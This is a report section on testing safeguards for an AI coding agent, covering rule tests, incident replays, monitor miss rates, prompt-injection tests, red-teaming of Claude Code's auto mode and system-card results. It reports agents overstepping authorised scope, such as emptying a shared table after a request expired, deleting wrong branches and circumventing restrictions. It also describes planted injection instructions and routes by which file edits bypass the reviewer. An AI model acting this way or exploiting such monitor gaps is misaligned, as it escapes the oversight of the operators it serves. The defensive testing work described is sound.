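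In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese announced mandatory reporting on 10 November, when his government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the published recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

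The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. A new regulator could then penalise AI companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has published the review's 18 recommendations, but Albanese suggested it withheld the full report for national security reasons.

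## Testing the safeguards

A broken safeguard can go unnoticed until it is needed. If a deny rule contains a typo, for example, the logs look normal as long as the agent never tries the forbidden command. The maintenance agent's operator can find such faults early by staging dangerous events on disposable copies of the company's systems, using fake secrets.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | When to run it |
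|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of fixed rules | Whether a rule gives the intended answer to each request tried | Whether the rules cover every dangerous request | After any change to the rules or the software |
| Replay of past incidents | Whether a known failure would get through again | Failures that nobody has seen yet | After any change to the model, instructions, rules or monitor |
| Synthetic dangerous actions | Error rates on the cases somebody wrote | Error rates on real work | With each new model or reviewer |
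| Prompt-injection tests | Whether known attacks work | Whether a new attack would work | With each new model, reviewer or source of outside text |
| Outside red-teaming | Weaknesses that the staff overlooked | How common such weaknesses are, or that none remain | Before giving the agent wider access, and after major changes |

### Testing rules and replaying incidents

A policy engine gives identical requests identical answers, so one run is enough to establish how it handles a particular request. For the policy that limits the maintenance agent's pushes, the tests could include:

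| Request | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Push to `agent/4812` | Allow |
| Push to `agent/4812`, overwriting history | Deny |
| Push to `main` | Deny |
| Push to `agent/4812` in another repository | Deny |

These tests cover only the policy engine. A harness that failed to enforce a "deny" would still let the push through, so the operator should also send the requests through the harness to a copy of the repository and check what changed there. The tests should include routes that the policy doesn't cover, such as a push from the shell, which should fail because the shell has no credential.

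How an operator replays an incident depends on which part of the system they want to test. To test a reviewer or monitor, the operator gives it the recorded session up to the dangerous action and checks its verdict, so the danger is present in every run. To test the agent, the operator restarts it from an earlier point and lets it choose its next step. This takes many runs because the agent may not repeat its mistake, a difficulty OpenAI had when it replayed the failures of a model it had paused.

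In session 4931, the agent emptied a shared table through a test after its request to do so had expired. The monitor should raise an alert once it has received both the expired request and the edit to the setup file, before the tests start. It should not raise one in a variant where an employee approved the request. Another variant can empty the table through a different file, to check that the monitor isn't tuned to one file name. The team should leave some incidents out of the tuning so that it can test the tuned monitor fairly.

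A company can base tests on other companies' incidents before it has any of its own. Anthropic published a transcript from its cybersecurity incidents for others to analyse. OpenAI reports that when it improved its long-running model's performance on tests derived from incidents, the model also behaved more safely in production, though it gives no figures. OpenAI advises making tests as long as real sessions, which is sensible because a ten-step test can't show whether an agent forgets an instruction after 500 steps.

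### Writing dangerous actions for a test

Most companies have too few real incidents to measure a miss rate precisely. Even Anthropic had only 52 overeager actions for its March test. If a reviewer misses a share *p* of *n* cases, a common estimate of the range in which the true rate lies is the 95% Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96:

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

With *p* = 9/52, this gives an interval of 9% to 30% for Anthropic's miss rate. The maintenance agent, estimated to complete 17 dangerous actions a month, could therefore complete anywhere from 9 to 30, even if its actions closely resemble those in Anthropic's sample. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of the estimated miss rate would take roughly 220 cases.

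A team can write that many artificial cases, but small changes in wording can change the result. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) ran four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks, about 7,500 runs in all, and recorded when they went beyond what the user had authorised. In the scenarios used for the comparison, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out the authorised scope, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when Qu removed only that statement. (This figure is unrelated to the 17% of overeager actions that Anthropic's reviewer missed.) Test prompts should therefore be worded the way employees write them, such as "Fix the crash on the order page", without an added list of limits.

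Each dangerous test case also needs a similar harmless one, so that the tests reveal a guardrail that blocks everything. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails on the same operation in four authorisation contexts. Its 160 test inputs come from only 40 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 160 unrelated cases would.

A reviewer's score also depends on what counts as a catch. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of recorded attacks. A session counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it. By that measure, a reviewer with a 30% chance of catching each dangerous action would score about 97% on sessions with ten such actions, if the chances were independent. A session could also count as caught even if the first refusal came after the harm.

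### The independent stress test of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) published what they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks of four kinds: cancelling jobs, deleting stored files, cleaning up branches and restarting services. Each task had a clear goal, but the tasks varied in how precisely they specified which items to change, how much the action could affect, and whether the system was for development or production.

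The researchers decided in advance which items the agent could change and which it had to preserve. In one task, for example, it could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but had to leave four other jobs alone, including a shared one. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. The published percentages imply these counts:

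| Route | Dangerous actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that the reviewer examined | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Edits to project files, which skip the reviewer | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Both | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it examined.

File edits explain only part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%, because the miss rate is still 70% without them. Most of the gap probably comes from the tasks, which the researchers deliberately made ambiguous. Most of the misses Anthropic had examined involved the same difficulty of deciding whether the user's words covered a particular action. Ji and colleagues found that the reviewer often flagged commands that deleted several branches at once but rarely flagged one that deleted a single wrong branch. The reviewer may need the output of earlier commands to recognise the wrong branch,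 but Anthropic withholds that output from it.

The test environment probably made file edits more common than they would be in many companies. It stored the state of jobs and other items in project files, and agents edited those files when they couldn't find the usual command-line tool. A real cluster normally keeps that information on a server, where the agent can't edit it as text. The result is more relevant to companies that keep their infrastructure settings in the repository. The maintenance agent isn't allowed to edit build or deployment settings, which prevents the most dangerous edits of this kind.

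Auto mode blocked more actions in production than in development, but many of the extra blocks were mistakes. Its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, and it still missed 74.7% of dangerous actions in production. The researchers suggest asking for confirmation of risky actions instead of refusing them.

A Claude model labelled the actions, and its labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 50. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. The test ran each task once, on invented systems, with the reviewer Anthropic used in April. Ji and colleagues warn against applying the result to production traffic and do not think it contradicts the 17% figure.

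The two figures can serve as rates for different kinds of request to the maintenance agent. If a tenth of the agent's 100 monthly dangerous attempts came from requests as ambiguous as these, and the rest resembled Anthropic's sample, about 23 would get through instead of 17. The operator can estimate the real share by reading a sample of employees' requests.

### Testing resistance to prompt injection

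To test the maintenance agent, the operator can plant an instruction in a fake bug report, put a decoy key in the sandbox and set up a server to stand in for the attacker's. The attack succeeds if the decoy reaches that server or the agent makes a forbidden change, regardless of what the agent writes in its reply. *CodeIPI*, a ready-made test for coding agents, uses 35 samples with planted instructions and 10 harmless ones. The agent works in a container with no network access and with decoys in the environment variables and a file.

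A much larger test supports Anthropic's claims for auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Attacks that succeeded with permission checks off |
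|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each | 0.09% on average for Anthropic's latest models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The test can't show much about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it (right-hand column), leaving it almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the model it protected was much easier to attack. Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying model, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

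Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the comparison. The attacks might therefore work better on newer Claude models than on a GPT model, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. But Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on the older one. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

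#### How much zero successes can prove

If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

For 720 independent trials, the bound is about 0.4%. But the 720 trials are 72 scenarios run ten times each, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails again, the test amounts to 72 trials and the bound is about 4%. The right bound is probably between the two. *CodeIPI* reports no false alarms for any model, but it used only 10 harmless samples, and by the same calculation a false-alarm rate as high as 26% would be compatible with that result.

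Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker can look for a different kind. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, later found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that made the agent run harmful code. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. The steps each looked reasonable alone and were harmful only in combination. Four successes in five runs give a very wide interval for the success rate, from 38% to 96%, but even the lower end is far above 4%.

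The two results are consistent because Rehberger's attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as informative and described auto mode as a convenience feature. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, considers Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field. Operators can use injection tests to check that known attacks still fail, but they have to rely on the sandbox and the agent's narrow permissions to limit the damage from new ones.

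### Apollo Research's red-teaming

Red-teamers try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic in which testers injected failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. They also used existing benchmarks and adaptive attacks.

The exercise lasted two weeks. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Apollo then tested it again on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

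The separate set is the better evidence, because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the attacks it had received. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks in that set that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old miss rate was 12% on this set too, the new rate would be:

**12% × ½ + 88% × 2% ≈ 7.8%**

This is close to the overall 7%, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. Neither company publishes the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. They also don't report whether false alarms rose. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't a miss rate for real traffic.

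Apollo Research also asks when a reviewer should intervene. A reviewer that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent makes it will stop some harmless work, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to prevent harm. Apollo has a stake in the results, since it sells a monitoring product and hopes to run more such exercises, but its recommendations led to a measured improvement.

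The maintenance agent's operator could hire two outside testers, one with a customer's access, who could only write bug reports, and one with an ordinary employee's access, who could assign work to the agent. Each would try to obtain a decoy key and change a marked record in a copy of production. A failed attempt is weak evidence of safety because a more skilled tester, or one with more time, might have succeeded. The test report should therefore state how long each tester tried and which methods they used.

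### Rates in the newest system cards

AI developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. An operator can use these results to choose between models, but the results depend heavily on the test.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of a test for destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where testers supplied the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. The rate therefore depends heavily on the test, and neither result predicts how often the model would destroy something in ordinary work.

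Rates from Anthropic's automated monitoring are much lower. Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and made unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. If each of the maintenance agent's million monthly actions took one response, that would mean fewer than 100 circumventions and fewer than 2 unauthorised transfers a month. The 0.01% upper bound happens to match the attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed in the monthly example. However, these rates include only detected incidents, and Anthropic's tasks may differ from bug fixing.

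Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports prompt-injection results similar to or better than Opus 5's. But when tested as an agent without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. The low refusal rate matters more for an agent that accepts requests from outsiders than for one that serves only trusted staff.

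OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, compared with 96.23% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

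OpenAI also found that, in realistic office and browsing tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or deletions. But according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, including simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the task's scope was explicit.

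Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI revised its card six days after publication to stress that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Repeating the tests after a change

These results apply to particular model versions. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the Opus 5.5 card. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic tested them for longer and with new kinds of evaluation. That testing can't cover the maintenance agent's own rules and tools, so the agent's operator would have to repeat the tests before switching models.

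A new model can require a new version of the harness, the software that runs it as an agent. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, used Claude Code 2.1.206 for its original runs. That version couldn't run Claude Opus 5, so the researchers tested Opus 5 on version 2.1.220 and recorded the exception. If an operator changes the model and the harness together and the miss rate rises, the operator can't tell from the test which change caused it. Running the old model on the new harness first would separate the two effects.

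Settings can also take effect differently from what their files suggest. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a project's settings file can't turn on auto mode. Claude Code ignores that line and uses its built-in default, even if the user's own settings specify another mode. The VS Code extension also applies settings in a different order from the terminal. The operator should therefore start a session the way employees do and check which mode it is in.

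Failed runs need careful counting. *Permission Denied* excluded the attempts in which Opus 5 couldn't run on the old version, because a model that never responds takes no dangerous actions and would look perfectly safe if those attempts counted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* keeps failed outputs in its denominators. One guardrail gave no valid answer for 67 of 160 inputs. Counting failed outputs is right for a reviewer, because in production the harness has to do something when no verdict arrives.

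The test itself can also be faulty. OpenAI had to correct some of Astra's published health scores because an evaluation was misconfigured. A few cases with known answers help catch such errors. For example, if a script deletes a file every time a case is run but the results show no deletion, the recording is broken.

To compare two versions of a reviewer, the operator should run both on the same cases and look at those where the verdicts differ. Suppose that on 200 dangerous actions, the new version misses 10 that the old one caught and catches 4 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 14 differing cases would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the new version is worse. The operator should still read the 10 new misses before installing the new version. If one would have exposed customer data, the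 operator should first block that action with a fixed rule or a narrower permission.
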